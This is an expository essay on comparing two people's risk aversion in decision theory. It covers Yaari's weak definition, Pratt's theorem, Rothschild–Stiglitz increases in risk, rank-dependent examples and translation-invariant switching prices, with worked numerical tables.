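# Comparing the risk aversion of two decision makers: monotonicity, translation invariance and transitivity

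## Random payoffs, increases in risk and aversion to them

In decision theory, risk aversion is a preference for safer sums of money over riskier sums that pay the same on average. Someone who would rather have 50 for certain than toss a coin for 100 or nothing shows risk aversion. Economists use it to explain why people buy insurance, why they divide their savings among several assets, and why shares have to pay more than bank deposits to attract buyers. Many of these explanations depend on how risk averse people are. If Bob insures his car in full and Ann takes a policy with a large deductible, it is natural to call Bob more risk averse.

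The meaning of that sentence is less obvious, because "riskier" has several reasonable readings and a person can dislike risk in more than one way. Before comparing Ann with Bob, it helps to define what they are choosing between and when either of them counts as risk averse.

### Payoffs and preferences

A random payoff is an amount of money that depends on which state of the world occurs. In the simplest setting there are n equally likely states, and a payoff is a list of n numbers. With four states, f = (20, 40, 60, 80) pays 20 in the first state, 40 in the second, and so on. A sure amount is a payoff with the same number in every state, and f + 5 pays 5 more than f in every state. Amounts can have different probabilities even though the states are equally likely, because the same amount can appear in several states. For example, a one-in-three chance of 90 is (90, 0, 0). *Risk Aversion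 and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2025) allows either this finite setting or a continuum of states, and most of the definitions below come from that paper.

Ann has a preference over payoffs. She may rank a payoff f at least as high as a payoff g, or g at least as high as f. If she does both, she is indifferent between them.

Her preference is law-invariant if she is indifferent between any two payoffs with the same probability distribution. She is then indifferent between (100, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 100), since each gives a one-in-four chance of 100. She can still have ordinary reasons for wanting money in one state rather than another, provided that the payoff includes everything she owns. Maccheroni and colleagues give the example of a grape grower who earns 0 if there is heavy rain and 1 otherwise. A policy paying 1 after heavy rain leaves the grower with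 1 whatever happens. A policy paying 1 after drought, which is just as likely, leaves 0 after heavy rain, 2 after drought and 1 in other weather. The two policies have the same distribution, but they lead to different distributions of total wealth, so a law-invariant preference over total wealth can favour the rain policy.

A preference is transitive if it ranks f at least as high as h whenever it ranks f at least as high as g and g at least as high as h. Someone who ignores differences under a dollar violates transitivity. They are indifferent between $0 and $0.60 and between $0.60 and $1.20, but they prefer $1.20 to $0.

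Continuity rules out sudden reversals of preference. Suppose that Ann ranks each payoff in one sequence at least as high as the corresponding payoff in another, and that the sequences converge to f and g respectively. If her preference is continuous, she also ranks f at least as high as g. Someone who compares averages first, and risk only to break ties, does not have a continuous preference. This person prefers a coin toss for 100 or 0 plus any bonus, however small, to a sure 50, but prefers the sure 50 when there is no bonus.

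None of these properties requires Ann to rank every pair of payoffs. Harry Markowitz's rule from portfolio theory ranks f at least as high as g when f has at least as high a mean and no higher a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The rule is law-invariant and transitive, but it doesn't rank f and g when f has both the higher mean and the higher variance.

### Two senses of liking more money

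The last basic property is that money is good. Economists use "monotone" for two versions of this idea, and the difference matters for what follows.

Maccheroni and colleagues call a preference monotone if it strictly favours f + c over f for every payoff f and every sure amount c above zero. If Ann's preference is monotone, for example, she strictly prefers to receive an extra 5 in every state. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, use "monotonicity" for a more demanding condition, which is more clearly called "respecting dominance". Under this condition, Ann never prefers one payoff to another if it is lower in some states and higher in none. If she respects dominance and is never indifferent to a sure gift, her preference is monotone, but a monotone preference need not respect dominance.

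For example, suppose Ann ranks payoffs by their mean minus half their variance. Adding a sure amount c to a payoff raises its mean by c and leaves its variance unchanged, so her score rises by c and she is monotone. Now suppose she is offered a free coin flip that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so it scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. A sure 0 scores 0, so Ann turns the coin flip down. She would even pay up to 7.5 to avoid it, although she cannot lose money on it.

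The trouble arises when the prize is large. A coin paying x or 0 scores x/2 − x²/8, which rises until x reaches 2, then falls, and is negative once x passes 4. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) generalizes this calculation. If the score is the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, the ranking is monotone among payoffs that never exceed their own mean by more than 1/θ. Outside that region, an extra unit in the best state can add more to the penalty than to the mean. The paper gives an example with θ = 2 and four equally likely states: (1, 2, 3, 4) scores 1.25, while (1, 2, 3, 5) scores only 0.5625.

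They regard this as a serious defect and propose a modified rule that agrees with the old one inside the safe region. The criticism is fair when mean minus variance is used as a guide to sensible choice. It is a weaker reason for including respect for dominance in the definition of risk aversion, since a theorem about risk may hold without it. He, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*, assume neither version of monotonicity so that their results cover Markowitz's rule.

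Penalties based on measures other than variance can have the same problem. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) models a person who subtracts a penalty for complexity from the ordinary value of a gamble. For money, one natural measure of complexity is the average distance of the outcomes from their median. In the simplest case, the ordinary value is the mean and the penalty is λ times the complexity. The coin paying 10 or 0 is then worth 5 − 5λ, so for any λ above 1 the person would refuse it even as a gift. Principi's model therefore needs an extra condition to respect dominance, which ties how strongly the person dislikes complexity to how steeply their utility rises with money.

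### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

The standard model of choice under risk is expected utility. Ann attaches a number u(x), the utility, to each sum of money x, and ranks payoffs by the average of these numbers over the states:

(1/n) · [u(f₁) + u(f₂) + … + u(fₙ)].

If u rises with x, she respects dominance. The shape of u determines her attitude to risk. A function is concave if each further unit of money adds no more than the unit before, so that its graph bends downwards or runs straight. With the concave function u(x) = √x, a coin toss for 100 or 0 has an average utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5, which is also the utility of a sure 25.

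That 25 is Ann's certainty equivalent for the coin toss, the sure amount she finds as good as the random payoff. Certainty equivalents can also be defined without expected utility. For the person who ranks by mean minus half the variance, the certainty equivalent is that score, because a sure amount has no variance. Transitivity and monotonicity together ensure that a random payoff f has at most one certainty equivalent. If two different sums were each as good as f, they would be as good as each other by transitivity, but monotonicity requires the larger to be better.

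The coin toss has a mean of 50, so Ann gives up 25 on average when she swaps it for its certainty equivalent. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 article, calls this gap the risk premium, or insurance premium. It remains the most common measure of how much someone dislikes a risk.

### When one payoff is riskier than another

An elementary spread is the smallest possible increase in risk. The states are equally likely, and the spread moves some amount δ from one state to another that already pays at least as much. In the example below, δ is 10 and moves from the second state to the third.

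| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 500 |
| g, after the spread | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 650 |

The change leaves the mean the same and moves probability away from the middle of the distribution. Anyone with a concave utility function dislikes it or is indifferent, because they value the ten units between 30 and 40 at least as much as the ten between 60 and 70.

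The general definition extends that last observation beyond a single transfer: f is less risky than g when every concave function has at least as high an expectation under f as under g. "Less risky" thus includes "equally risky". Two payoffs related in this way must have the same mean, since x and −x are both concave. The definition goes back to *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970), which starts with several informal ideas of what makes one gamble more variable than another and proves that three of them are equivalent.

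One of the three ideas is that everyone with concave utility dislikes a change from f to g. The second is that g has the same distribution as f plus noise that averages zero whatever value f takes. In the table, suppose someone holds f and must play a further bet whenever it pays 40 or 60. From 40, the bet leads to 30 with probability 3/4 and to 70 with probability 1/4; from 60, the probabilities are swapped. Each bet is fair, and the final distribution is that of g. The third idea is that g has more weight in the tails, meaning that it can be obtained from f, at least in the limit, by repeatedly shifting probability from the centre outwards while holding the mean fixed.

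Rothschild and Stiglitz also give a test, which is easy to apply by hand when the states are equally likely. We sort each payoff's values from worst to best and keep a running total. The less risky payoff's total is at least as high at every step, and the two totals are equal at the end. The totals are 20, 60, 120 and 200 for f, and 20, 50, 120 and 200 for g.

Many pairs fail the test in both directions. Compare (20, 60, 60, 60) with (30, 30, 50, 90). Both have a mean of 50, but their running totals cross, being 20, 80, 140 and 200 for the first and 30, 60, 110 and 200 for the second. The first is safer as measured by variance, which is 300 against 600, yet people with concave utility can disagree about which payoff is better. Someone who cares only about money up to 30 prefers the second because its worst outcome is better, while someone who cares only about money up to 60 prefers the first.

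Rothschild and Stiglitz show that whenever the totals cross like this, some risk averters prefer one payoff and some prefer the other. They conclude that variance is a poor definition of risk, because a payoff can have a lower variance without being less risky, although a less risky payoff never has the higher variance. But their definition leaves many pairs of payoffs unranked, and a theory built on it does not determine how a risk-averse person should choose between them.

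### Two ways to be risk averse

A person is weakly risk averse if she ranks the mean of every random payoff, received for certain, at least as high as the payoff itself. Economists trace this notion to Arrow and Pratt, and it concerns only the complete removal of risk. Cohen (1995) observes in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models* that, in terms of certainty equivalents, it amounts to a risk premium that is never negative. A person is strongly risk averse if she ranks a payoff f at least as high as a payoff g whenever f is less risky than g. This notion comes from Rothschild and Stiglitz and also covers partial reductions in risk.

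Strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion, because the mean of a payoff is always less risky than the payoff. The person who ranks payoffs by mean minus half the variance is strongly risk averse, because variance never falls when risk increases, but she still refuses the free coin.

Under expected utility, weak and strong risk aversion coincide. Suppose that Ann is weakly risk averse, and consider a payoff that gives x in half the states and y in the other half. She ranks getting the midpoint for certain at least as high, so u((x + y)/2) is at least the average of u(x) and u(y). If this holds for all x and y and u is continuous, u is concave. The definition of "less risky" already covers such functions, so Ann is also strongly risk averse. Cohen remarks that economists have often treated the two notions as identical for this reason, although they coincide only under expected utility.

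Outside expected utility, the two notions of risk aversion can differ, even for someone whose preference is law-invariant, transitive, continuous and monotone. Suppose Ann sorts the four amounts in a payoff from worst to best and scores the payoff by their weighted sum, with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. This is an instance of rank-dependent utility, in which the weight on an outcome depends on its place in the order. Her score is the worst amount plus a weighted sum of the three steps up from each amount to the next. The steps have weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, while her probabilities of getting them are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. No step's weight exceeds its probability, so her score never exceeds the mean and she is weakly risk averse.

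Yet f in the table scores 46 and g scores 48, so Ann prefers g, the riskier of the two, even though she would take a sure 50 over either. All her weights are positive, so she respects dominance, and her choice does not come from preferring less money to more.

Cohen reports a less artificial case, due to Michael Landsberger and Isaac Meilijson, with a thousand equally likely states. The first payoff loses 2 million in one state, wins 2 million in another, loses 1,000 in 498 states, wins 1,000 in 498 more, and pays nothing in the remaining two. The second loses 2 million in two states, wins 2 million in two, and pays nothing in the other 996. The second is riskier by every concave function, although it pays exactly the mean in 996 states. Cohen thinks that many weakly risk-averse people would choose it. No experiment backs this guess, and doubling the chance of losing 2 million is a lot to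 accept to get rid of a bet over 1,000. But the choice is coherent, and no expected-utility maximiser who is weakly risk averse could strictly prefer the second payoff.

Weak risk aversion concerns one person's choice between a payoff and its mean, and strong risk aversion concerns one person's choice between a payoff and a less risky one with the same mean. Neither definition ranks Ann and Bob when both are risk averse or when neither is. To call Bob more risk averse than Ann, we need a condition that relates their two preferences.

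## The weak definition: comparing sure amounts with random payoffs

The weak definition compares Ann and Bob only by how they choose between a sure amount and a random payoff. Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann if, whenever she ranks a sure amount γ at least as high as a payoff f, he does too. The economist Menahem Yaari proposed this definition in *Some remarks on measures of risk aversion and on their uses* (1969), an essay on how risk aversion changes with wealth and other circumstances.

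Ann's acceptance set for a sure 25 contains every payoff that she would rather have than 25. If Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann, his acceptance set for 25 lies inside hers, and the same is true for every other sure amount. Yaari had already devoted a section to acceptance sets in *Convexity in the theory of choice under risk* (1965).

Suppose Ann and Bob both maximise expected utility, Ann with u(x) = √x and Bob with u(x) = ln x, the natural logarithm. Someone offers them a coin toss in place of a sure 25. For a given payoff on tails, the table shows how much heads must pay to make each of them indifferent between the toss and the sure 25. It also includes a risk-neutral person, who ranks payoffs by their means.

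| Tails pays | Risk-neutral person | Ann, √x | Bob, ln x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 39.1 |
| 9 | 41 | 49 | 69.4 |
| 4 | 46 | 64 | 156.3 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 625 |

On a graph with the tails payoff on one axis and the heads payoff on the other, the three boundaries meet at (25, 25), where the toss carries no risk. The boundaries move further apart as the difference between the two payoffs grows, and Bob's stays furthest out.

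### The definition in terms of certainty equivalents

Let U_A(f) and U_B(f) be Ann's and Bob's certainty equivalents of a payoff f. Suppose that both preferences are monotone and transitive and that every payoff has a certainty equivalent for both Ann and Bob. Then Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann exactly when U_B(f) ≤ U_A(f) for every payoff f.

To prove this, suppose first that Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann. Ann is indifferent between f and the sure sum U_A(f), so she ranks U_A(f) at least as high as f. By the definition, Bob does too. He is indifferent between f and U_B(f), so by transitivity he ranks U_A(f) at least as high as U_B(f). By monotonicity, he strictly prefers the larger of two sure sums, so U_B(f) cannot be larger than U_A(f). This half of the proof uses Bob's transitivity and monotonicity, but requires only that Ann has a certainty equivalent.

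The converse requires both Ann's and Bob's preferences to be monotone and transitive. Suppose that U_B(f) ≤ U_A(f) for every f, and that Ann ranks γ at least as high as f. Then she ranks γ at least as high as U_A(f) by transitivity, so γ ≥ U_A(f) by monotonicity, and therefore γ ≥ U_B(f). If γ = U_B(f), Bob is indifferent between γ and f. If γ > U_B(f), he prefers γ to U_B(f) by monotonicity, and so ranks γ at least as high as f by transitivity.

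Neither half uses law-invariance, continuity or respect for dominance. Suppose Ann ranks payoffs by the mean minus half the variance, and Bob by the mean minus the variance. Neither of them respects dominance, but the definition still ranks Bob as more risk averse, as one would hope, because his certainty equivalent is never above Ann's.

Monotonicity still matters. Without it, someone who is indifferent between all payoffs would count as weakly more risk averse than everybody, because they rank every sure amount at least as high as any other payoff.

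The definition also needs care when certainty equivalents don't exist. Markowitz's rule ranks a sure amount at least as high as f when the amount is no lower than f's mean. A risk-neutral person ranks the sure amount at least as high in exactly the same cases, so each is weakly more risk averse than the other. Yet the risk-neutral person will give up a sure 50 for a coin toss that pays 120 or 0, while Markowitz's rule never ranks a sure amount below a payoff that has any variance.

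*Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) and *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) use a fuller version of Yaari's definition, which also requires Bob to strictly prefer γ to f whenever Ann does. This version separates Markowitz's rule from the risk-neutral person. If γ equals the mean of a risky f, Markowitz's rule ranks γ strictly above f while the risk-neutral person is indifferent, so only Markowitz's rule can count as the more risk averse. For monotone, transitive preferences with certainty equivalents, the added requirement changes nothing, because any sum above U_A(f) is then also above U_B(f).

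### Pratt's theorem

Under expected utility, a condition on the two utility functions can replace all these comparisons. Yaari (1986), in *Univariate and multivariate comparisons of risk aversion*, credits Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt with developing the framework independently in the 1960s.

A more risk-averse person should have a more sharply curved utility function. The second derivative u'' measures curvature, but on its own it is a poor index of risk aversion. Crawford (1991) points out in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* that rescaling the utility function changes u''. Multiplying u by ten, for example, makes u'' ten times as large without changing any choice. Dividing −u'' by the slope u' cancels the scale and gives the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u''(x)/u'(x).

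Let u_A and u_B be twice differentiable with positive slopes. Pratt's theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- Bob's coefficient is at least Ann's at every sum of money x.
- Bob's utility is a concave transform of Ann's, meaning that u_B(x) = φ(u_A(x)) for some increasing concave function φ.
- Bob's certainty equivalent for every payoff is at most Ann's, so his risk premium is at least hers.

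Because both utilities increase, some increasing φ always links them, and the only question is whether it is concave. Differentiating u_B(x) = φ(u_A(x)) twice and dividing by the slope gives

−u_B''/u_B' = −u_A''/u_A' − (φ''/φ') · u_A'.

Since φ' and u_A' are positive, Bob's coefficient is at least Ann's everywhere if and only if φ'' ≤ 0 everywhere, that is, φ is concave.

The step to certainty equivalents uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Crawford proves it with a Taylor expansion. For a random number y with mean m,

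φ(y) = φ(m) + (y − m) · φ'(m) + ½ (y − m)² · φ''(z)

for some z between y and m. The middle term averages to zero and the last is never positive, so the average of φ(y) is at most φ(m). Now write E for the expectation and apply this to y = u_A(f):

u_B(U_B(f)) = E[φ(u_A(f))] ≤ φ(E[u_A(f)]) = φ(u_A(U_A(f))) = u_B(U_A(f)).

Since u_B increases, U_B(f) ≤ U_A(f).

Conversely, if Bob's certainty equivalent is no higher than Ann's for every coin toss between two amounts, then φ is concave. Let f pay x or y with equal probability, and let s and t be Ann's utilities for the two amounts. Her certainty equivalent has utility (s + t)/2 to her, and therefore φ((s + t)/2) to Bob. His certainty equivalent is no higher than hers, so his expected utility, ½φ(s) + ½φ(t), is at most φ((s + t)/2). Since this holds for all s and t and φ is continuous, φ is concave.

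Exponential utilities make the theorem easy to check. The function u(x) = −exp(−ax) has a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of a at every x. Give Ann a = 1 and Bob a = 2. Then u_B = −(u_A)², which is an increasing, concave function of u_A because u_A is always negative. The certainty equivalent of f is −(1/a) · ln E[exp(−af)]. For a bet that wins or loses 1 with equal probability, this is −0.4338 for Ann and −0.6625 for Bob. The bet has a mean of zero, so Ann would pay up to 0.4338 to avoid it and Bob up to 0.6625.

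Bob's coefficient is twice Ann's, but his premium is only about one and a half times hers. For small risks, the premium is approximately half the coefficient times the variance. With stakes of 0.1, Ann's premium is 0.0050 and Bob's is 0.0099, so the ratio is almost the same as that of their coefficients. With stakes of 10, the premiums are 9.31 and 9.65, because each of them would pay nearly the whole possible loss to avoid the risk. Bob's premium is larger at any stake, but the ratio of the coefficients approximates the ratio of the premiums only when the stakes are small.

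Ann and Bob can also be the same person at two levels of wealth. Crawford develops this reading as a corollary. With logarithmic utility, the coefficient at wealth x is 1/x, so it falls as wealth grows. Someone who owns 10 would pay 1.34 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 5, but only 0.64 if they owned 20.

### Comparison with a risk-neutral person

Suppose Ann ranks payoffs by their means. She is then indifferent between any payoff f and its mean, so if Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann, he must rank the mean at least as high as f. Bob is therefore weakly risk averse in the sense of Arrow and Pratt.

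The converse holds if Bob's preference is monotone and transitive. When Ann ranks γ at least as high as f, γ is at least the mean of f, so Bob ranks γ at least as high as the mean by monotonicity. If Bob is weakly risk-averse, he also ranks the mean at least as high as f, so by transitivity he ranks γ at least as high as f.

Weak risk aversion is therefore a special case of the comparison, with a risk-neutral person as the benchmark. Maccheroni and colleagues use the switching price to restate the general comparison as the condition that Bob would pay at least as much as Ann to swap any payoff for its mean.

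The benchmark also carries over a limitation. The rank-dependent scorer described earlier never valued a payoff above its mean, so the scorer counts as weakly more risk averse than a risk-neutral person. Yet the scorer preferred g to the less risky f, while a risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two.

### Ranking more than two people

The relation "weakly more risk averse than" is transitive. If Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann, and Carol is weakly more risk averse than Bob, then any sure amount that Ann ranks at least as high as a random payoff f is also ranked at least as high as f by Bob, and therefore by Carol. This holds even if their individual preferences are not transitive.

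Many pairs of people cannot be ranked by risk aversion. Suppose Ann has logarithmic utility and Bob has exponential utility with a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.02. Ann's coefficient, 1/x, is higher than Bob's when x is below 50 and lower when x is above 50.

| Coin toss for | Ann's certainty equivalent | Bob's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 30 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| 100 or 300 | 173.2 | 133.7 |

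Ann is more cautious about small sums and Bob about large ones, so neither is weakly more risk averse than the other. Crawford thinks we should expect only a partial ordering, because the condition on certainty equivalents has to hold for every distribution. That seems right, since ranking Ann against Bob with a single number would require weighting small gambles relative to large ones, and their choices don't determine those weights.

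Even when the weak definition does not rank two people, their preferences can have a least upper bound. If Carol's certainty equivalent for each payoff is the lower of Ann's and Bob's (17.3 for one toss and 133.7 for the other), she is weakly more risk averse than both. Anybody else who is weakly more risk averse than both is also weakly more risk averse than Carol, so her preferences are the least upper bound of Ann's and Bob's. *Single-crossing dominance* shows that a least upper bound exists and is unique for sets of monotone preferences with certainty equivalents, and calls preferences like Carol's cautious. Carol need not maximise expected utility, even though Ann and Bob both do.

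### Agreement on sure outcomes

A sure amount is itself a payoff, so the definition also applies to choices that involve no risk. If Ann ranks 60 above 50, Bob must rank 60 at least as high as 50. This condition always holds for monotone people when the outcomes are money, because they all prefer the larger sum, but it can fail for other outcomes. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and Bob prefers coffee to tea, neither is weakly more risk averse than the other, however they feel about gambles.

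Bommier, Chassagnon and Le Grand (2010), in *Comparative Risk Aversion*, take up a case in which economists often overlook this. The outcomes are amounts of consumption in two periods, c₁ and c₂, and a popular utility function is

(c₁^(1−ρ) + c₂^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ),

with ρ as the supposed measure of risk aversion. Give Ann ρ = ½ and Bob ρ = 2, and offer them a choice between consuming 49 now and 196 later, or 100 in both periods. Nothing is uncertain. Ann takes the uneven stream, which has the higher total, and Bob takes the even one. A higher ρ makes a person dislike variation over time as well as variation across states, so a difference in saving between Ann and Bob may have nothing to do with risk. Following the economists Kihlstrom and Mirman, Bommier and colleagues accept comparisons of risk aversion only between people who rank all sure outcomes in the same way.

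If two people rank sure outcomes the same way, their risk aversion can be compared even when the outcomes are not money. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have partial sight and can choose an operation that leads either to full sight or to blindness. Both maximize expected utility, with utility 0 for blindness and 1 for full sight, but partial sight has utility 0.5 for Ann and 0.8 for Bob. Ann chooses the operation if its chance of success is above 50 percent, while Bob requires a chance above 80 percent. Bob is therefore weakly more risk averse, even though the outcomes are not sums of money and cannot be averaged.

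For any three outcomes in ascending order, each person has a ratio, which is the utility gain from the middle outcome to the best divided by the utility loss from the middle outcome to the worst. In the example, this ratio is 1 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob. Curello and colleagues prove that, under expected utility, Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann exactly when the two agree on sure outcomes and his ratio is never above hers. Equivalently, his utility is a concave transform of hers, as in Pratt's theorem. Curello and colleagues found that few economists knew the theorem holds beyond money, and they could find no complete proof in the literature.

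### What a finite set of outcomes changes

When the list of outcomes is finite, as with the three states of sight, the coefficient −u''/u' is undefined because u cannot be differentiated. A gamble may also lack a certainty equivalent. For example, if Ann finds a gamble better than blindness and worse than partial sight, no sure outcome is exactly as good for her as the gamble. Yaari's definition still applies because it uses neither the coefficient nor certainty equivalents, and under expected utility the concave transform still characterises it.

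Two people who are not comparable over all sums of money can also become comparable when only a few outcomes are possible. For example, if the only prizes are 10, 20 and 30, Ann with logarithmic utility is weakly more risk averse than Bob with exponential utility, but over all sums neither is weakly more risk averse than the other.

The same can happen outside expected utility. Suppose that Ann is risk neutral and Bob uses rank-dependent utility. Bob weights each step up in payoff by w(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the higher amount. The graph of w joins (0, 0), (0.2, 0.25), (0.9, 0.75) and (1, 1) with straight lines, so he overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. A 20 percent chance of 100 is worth 25 to him and 20 to her. If each can swap this gamble for a sure 22, Ann takes the 22 and Bob keeps the gamble, so he is not weakly more risk averse than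 she is.

Now let 0, 50 and 100 be the only possible outcomes. A sure 22 is no longer available, and 50 is the only sure outcome that poses a real choice. If q is the chance of 100 and r the chance of at least 50, the gamble is worth 50(q + r) to Ann and 50(w(q) + w(r)) to Bob. Ann takes the sure 50 when q + r ≤ 1. In that case r is at most 1 − q, so w(q) + w(r) is at most w(q) + w(1 − q), which never exceeds 1 with Bob's weights. Bob therefore takes the sure 50 whenever Ann does, so he is weakly more risk averse than Ann when these are the only outcomes.

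Curved utility can hide optimism in the same way. Suppose Bob has utility √x and treats every chance p as p + p(1 − p)/8. If the only outcomes are 1, 4 and 9, he is weakly more risk averse than a risk-neutral Ann. He isn't weakly more risk averse over all sums of money, because he prefers a coin toss between 101 and 99 to a sure 100. A ranking of two people based on an experiment with only a few prizes can therefore be correct for those prizes but wrong for money in general.

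### The case for the definition

The definition is appealing largely because it requires few assumptions. One can state it for people whose preferences are incomplete, intransitive or insensitive to dominance, and one needs further assumptions only to translate it into certainty equivalents or utility functions. It doesn't rely on means, so it works where outcomes are not numbers.

The weak definition also concerns observable choices. If Ann accepts a sure 40 in place of some gamble and Bob would rather keep the gamble, those two choices show that Bob is not weakly more risk averse than Ann. No finite number of choices can prove that he is, unless we assume a model that links different choices, such as expected utility, but the same is true of most general claims about preferences.

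The main theorem of Curello and colleagues suggests that even a definition this weak is useful in theory. They study people who can fall back on an outside option after seeing how a gamble turns out, as the owners of a failed company can fall back on limited liability. For example, someone with utility √x has a certainty equivalent of 25 for a coin toss that pays 100 or 0. If they also have a fallback worth 25 that turns out to be available half the time, the expected utility of the bad outcome rises from 0 to 2.5, and the certainty equivalent of the toss rises to 39.1.

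Curello and colleagues prove that under expected utility an outside option always makes a person less risk averse in Yaari's sense. They also prove the converse that, under mild conditions on the two utility functions, an outside option could account for any observed fall in risk aversion. Adding a background risk, such as an uncertain income, can however make someone more willing to take one gamble and less willing to take another.

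Bommier and colleagues raise the most serious objection. They accept that a more risk-averse person must have lower certainty equivalents, but deny that this is enough to establish greater risk aversion, because nobody can choose a completely certain life. A homeowner who insures against fire still faces illness and unemployment, and an investor who sells half their shares still owns the other half. The weak definition compares what Ann and Bob would give up to be free of all risk, but most decisions economists want to explain only reduce risk.

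## Putting a price on the swap, and when the price is translation invariant

To compare people over changes that only reduce risk, we need to know what each of them would pay to replace one random payoff with another. Suppose Ann holds g and can have f instead. Her switching price ρ(g,f) is the amount r that makes f − r as good to her as g. She pays r in every state, so the payment carries no risk. A positive price is the most she would pay for the swap. If the price is negative, −r is the least compensation she would accept for taking f.

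For example, take two equally likely states, with g = (0, 80) and f = (16, 64). Moving 16 from the worse state of f to the better one gives g, so f is less risky. If Ann maximises expected utility with u(x) = √x, her expected utility from g is ½√80, or about 4.47. Her price solves

½√(16 − r) + ½√(64 − r) = 4.47,

which gives r = 12.8. After paying, she holds (3.2, 51.2), and she likes that exactly as much as g.

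### Existence, uniqueness and sign

Monotonicity and transitivity together allow at most one price for each swap. If r is smaller than s, then f − r and f − s cannot both be as good as g. Transitivity would make them equally good, but f − r is f − s plus a sure gain, so monotonicity makes it strictly better. Without monotonicity the price can be meaningless, because every number is a switching price for someone who is indifferent between all payoffs.

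A preference can be monotone and transitive without a price existing for every swap. Markowitz's rule has both properties, but subtracting a sure sum from f leaves its variance unchanged, so no payment can make f as good as a payoff with a different variance. A price can also fail to exist under Ann's square-root utility. Suppose she holds a sure 0 and can swap it for f. Paying 16 would leave her with (0, 48), which is still better than 0, but if she paid more she could end up with a negative amount, for which √x is undefined. A preference is priced if a switching price exists for every pair of payoffs. Maccheroni and colleagues call such a preference "secular". They observe that the weak definition requires less, because it only uses prices for swaps into sure amounts. These prices exist if every payoff has a certainty equivalent and larger sure sums are better.

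Suppose from here on that Ann's preference is law-invariant, transitive, monotone and priced. Then she ranks f at least as high as g exactly when the price ρ(g,f) is zero or positive. If it is, f is at least as good as f − ρ(g,f), which is as good as g. If the price is negative, f − ρ(g,f) is f plus a sure gain, so g is strictly better than f. Ann can therefore rank every pair of payoffs, so an incomplete preference cannot satisfy all these conditions.

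The price also contains the certainty equivalent. By definition 0 − ρ(g,0) is as good as g, so −ρ(g,0) is the certainty equivalent U(g).

Because Ann's preference is law-invariant, her price depends only on the two distributions, not on how f and g vary together. She gives up g when she takes f, so it doesn't matter whether f pays well in the same states as g. Correlation does matter when she adds something to what she already owns. For example, if the grape grower from earlier has square-root utility, and heavy rain, drought and other weather are equally likely, the grower would pay 0.35 more for the rain policy than for the drought policy.

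If Ann's preference is continuous, so is her price, meaning that ρ(gₙ,fₙ) converges to ρ(g,f) when the payoffs gₙ and fₙ converge to g and f. To prove this, Maccheroni and colleagues first show that any bound on the prices ρ(gₙ,fₙ) also holds for ρ(g,f). If every ρ(gₙ,fₙ) is at most k, Ann ranks gₙ at least as high as fₙ − k for every n. By continuity she ranks g at least as high as f − k, so ρ(g,f) is at most k too. The same argument works for lower bounds. If the prices did not converge to ρ(g,f), infinitely many of them would be above it, or infinitely many below it, by at least some fixed margin. Those prices would then have a bound that ρ(g,f) violates, which is a contradiction.

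### Adding money to one payoff or to both

A sure sum added to f alone always raises the price by that sum:

ρ(g, f + c) = ρ(g,f) + c.

If Ann would pay 12.8 for f, she would pay 17.8 for f plus a sure 5, since she ends up with the same payoff either way. For any preference with well-defined prices, adding a constant to a payoff raises its price by that constant.

Adding the sum to both payoffs is another matter. It amounts to making Ann richer before she chooses, and her price can then change.

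| Ann holds | She is offered | Switching price |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 80) | (16, 64) | 12.8 |
| (0, 80) | (116, 164) | 112.8 |
| (100, 180) | (116, 164) | 1.87 |

With an extra 100 in every state, she would pay only 1.87 for the same reduction in risk.

A preference is translation-invariant if adding the same sure amount to two payoffs never changes how it ranks them. For such a preference, ρ(g + c, f + c) = ρ(g,f), because adding c to both f − ρ(g,f) and g leaves them equally good. Since f is as good as U(f), f + c is also as good as U(f) + c, so U(f + c) = U(f) + c. The price then takes a very simple form. The payoff f − ρ(g,f) has certainty equivalent U(f) − ρ(g,f), and this must equal U(g), so

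ρ(g,f) = U(f) − U(g).

This formula fails for Ann, who has square-root utility. Her certainty equivalents are 36 for f and 20 for g, a difference of 16, but she would pay only 12.8 to swap g for f. Paying makes her poorer, which makes the risk in f bother her more. If f were a sure amount, the formula would hold for her too.

Maccheroni and colleagues interpret ρ(g,f) as a measure of how strongly a person prefers f to g. This interpretation needs care when the preference isn't translation invariant. For example, Ann is indifferent between f and a sure 36, but if she held g, she would pay 12.8 to swap it for f and 16 to swap it for the sure 36.

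### Earlier versions of the price

Economists had a more general form of this price before they applied it to risk. The benefit function in David Luenberger's *Benefit functions and duality* (1992) measures how many units of a reference bundle a consumer can give up from a given bundle of goods while staying at or above a target level of utility. If the goods are money in different states, the reference bundle is one unit of money in every state, and the target is the utility of g, then the benefit function of f equals ρ(g,f).

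In *Benefit and Distance Functions*, Chambers, Chung and Färe (1995) list the identity for adding money only to f as one of the function's basic properties. They report that Luenberger traced the idea to Jules Dupuit, who wrote about the value of public works in the nineteenth century, and that Blackorby and Donaldson used a version of it in 1980 to measure inequality.

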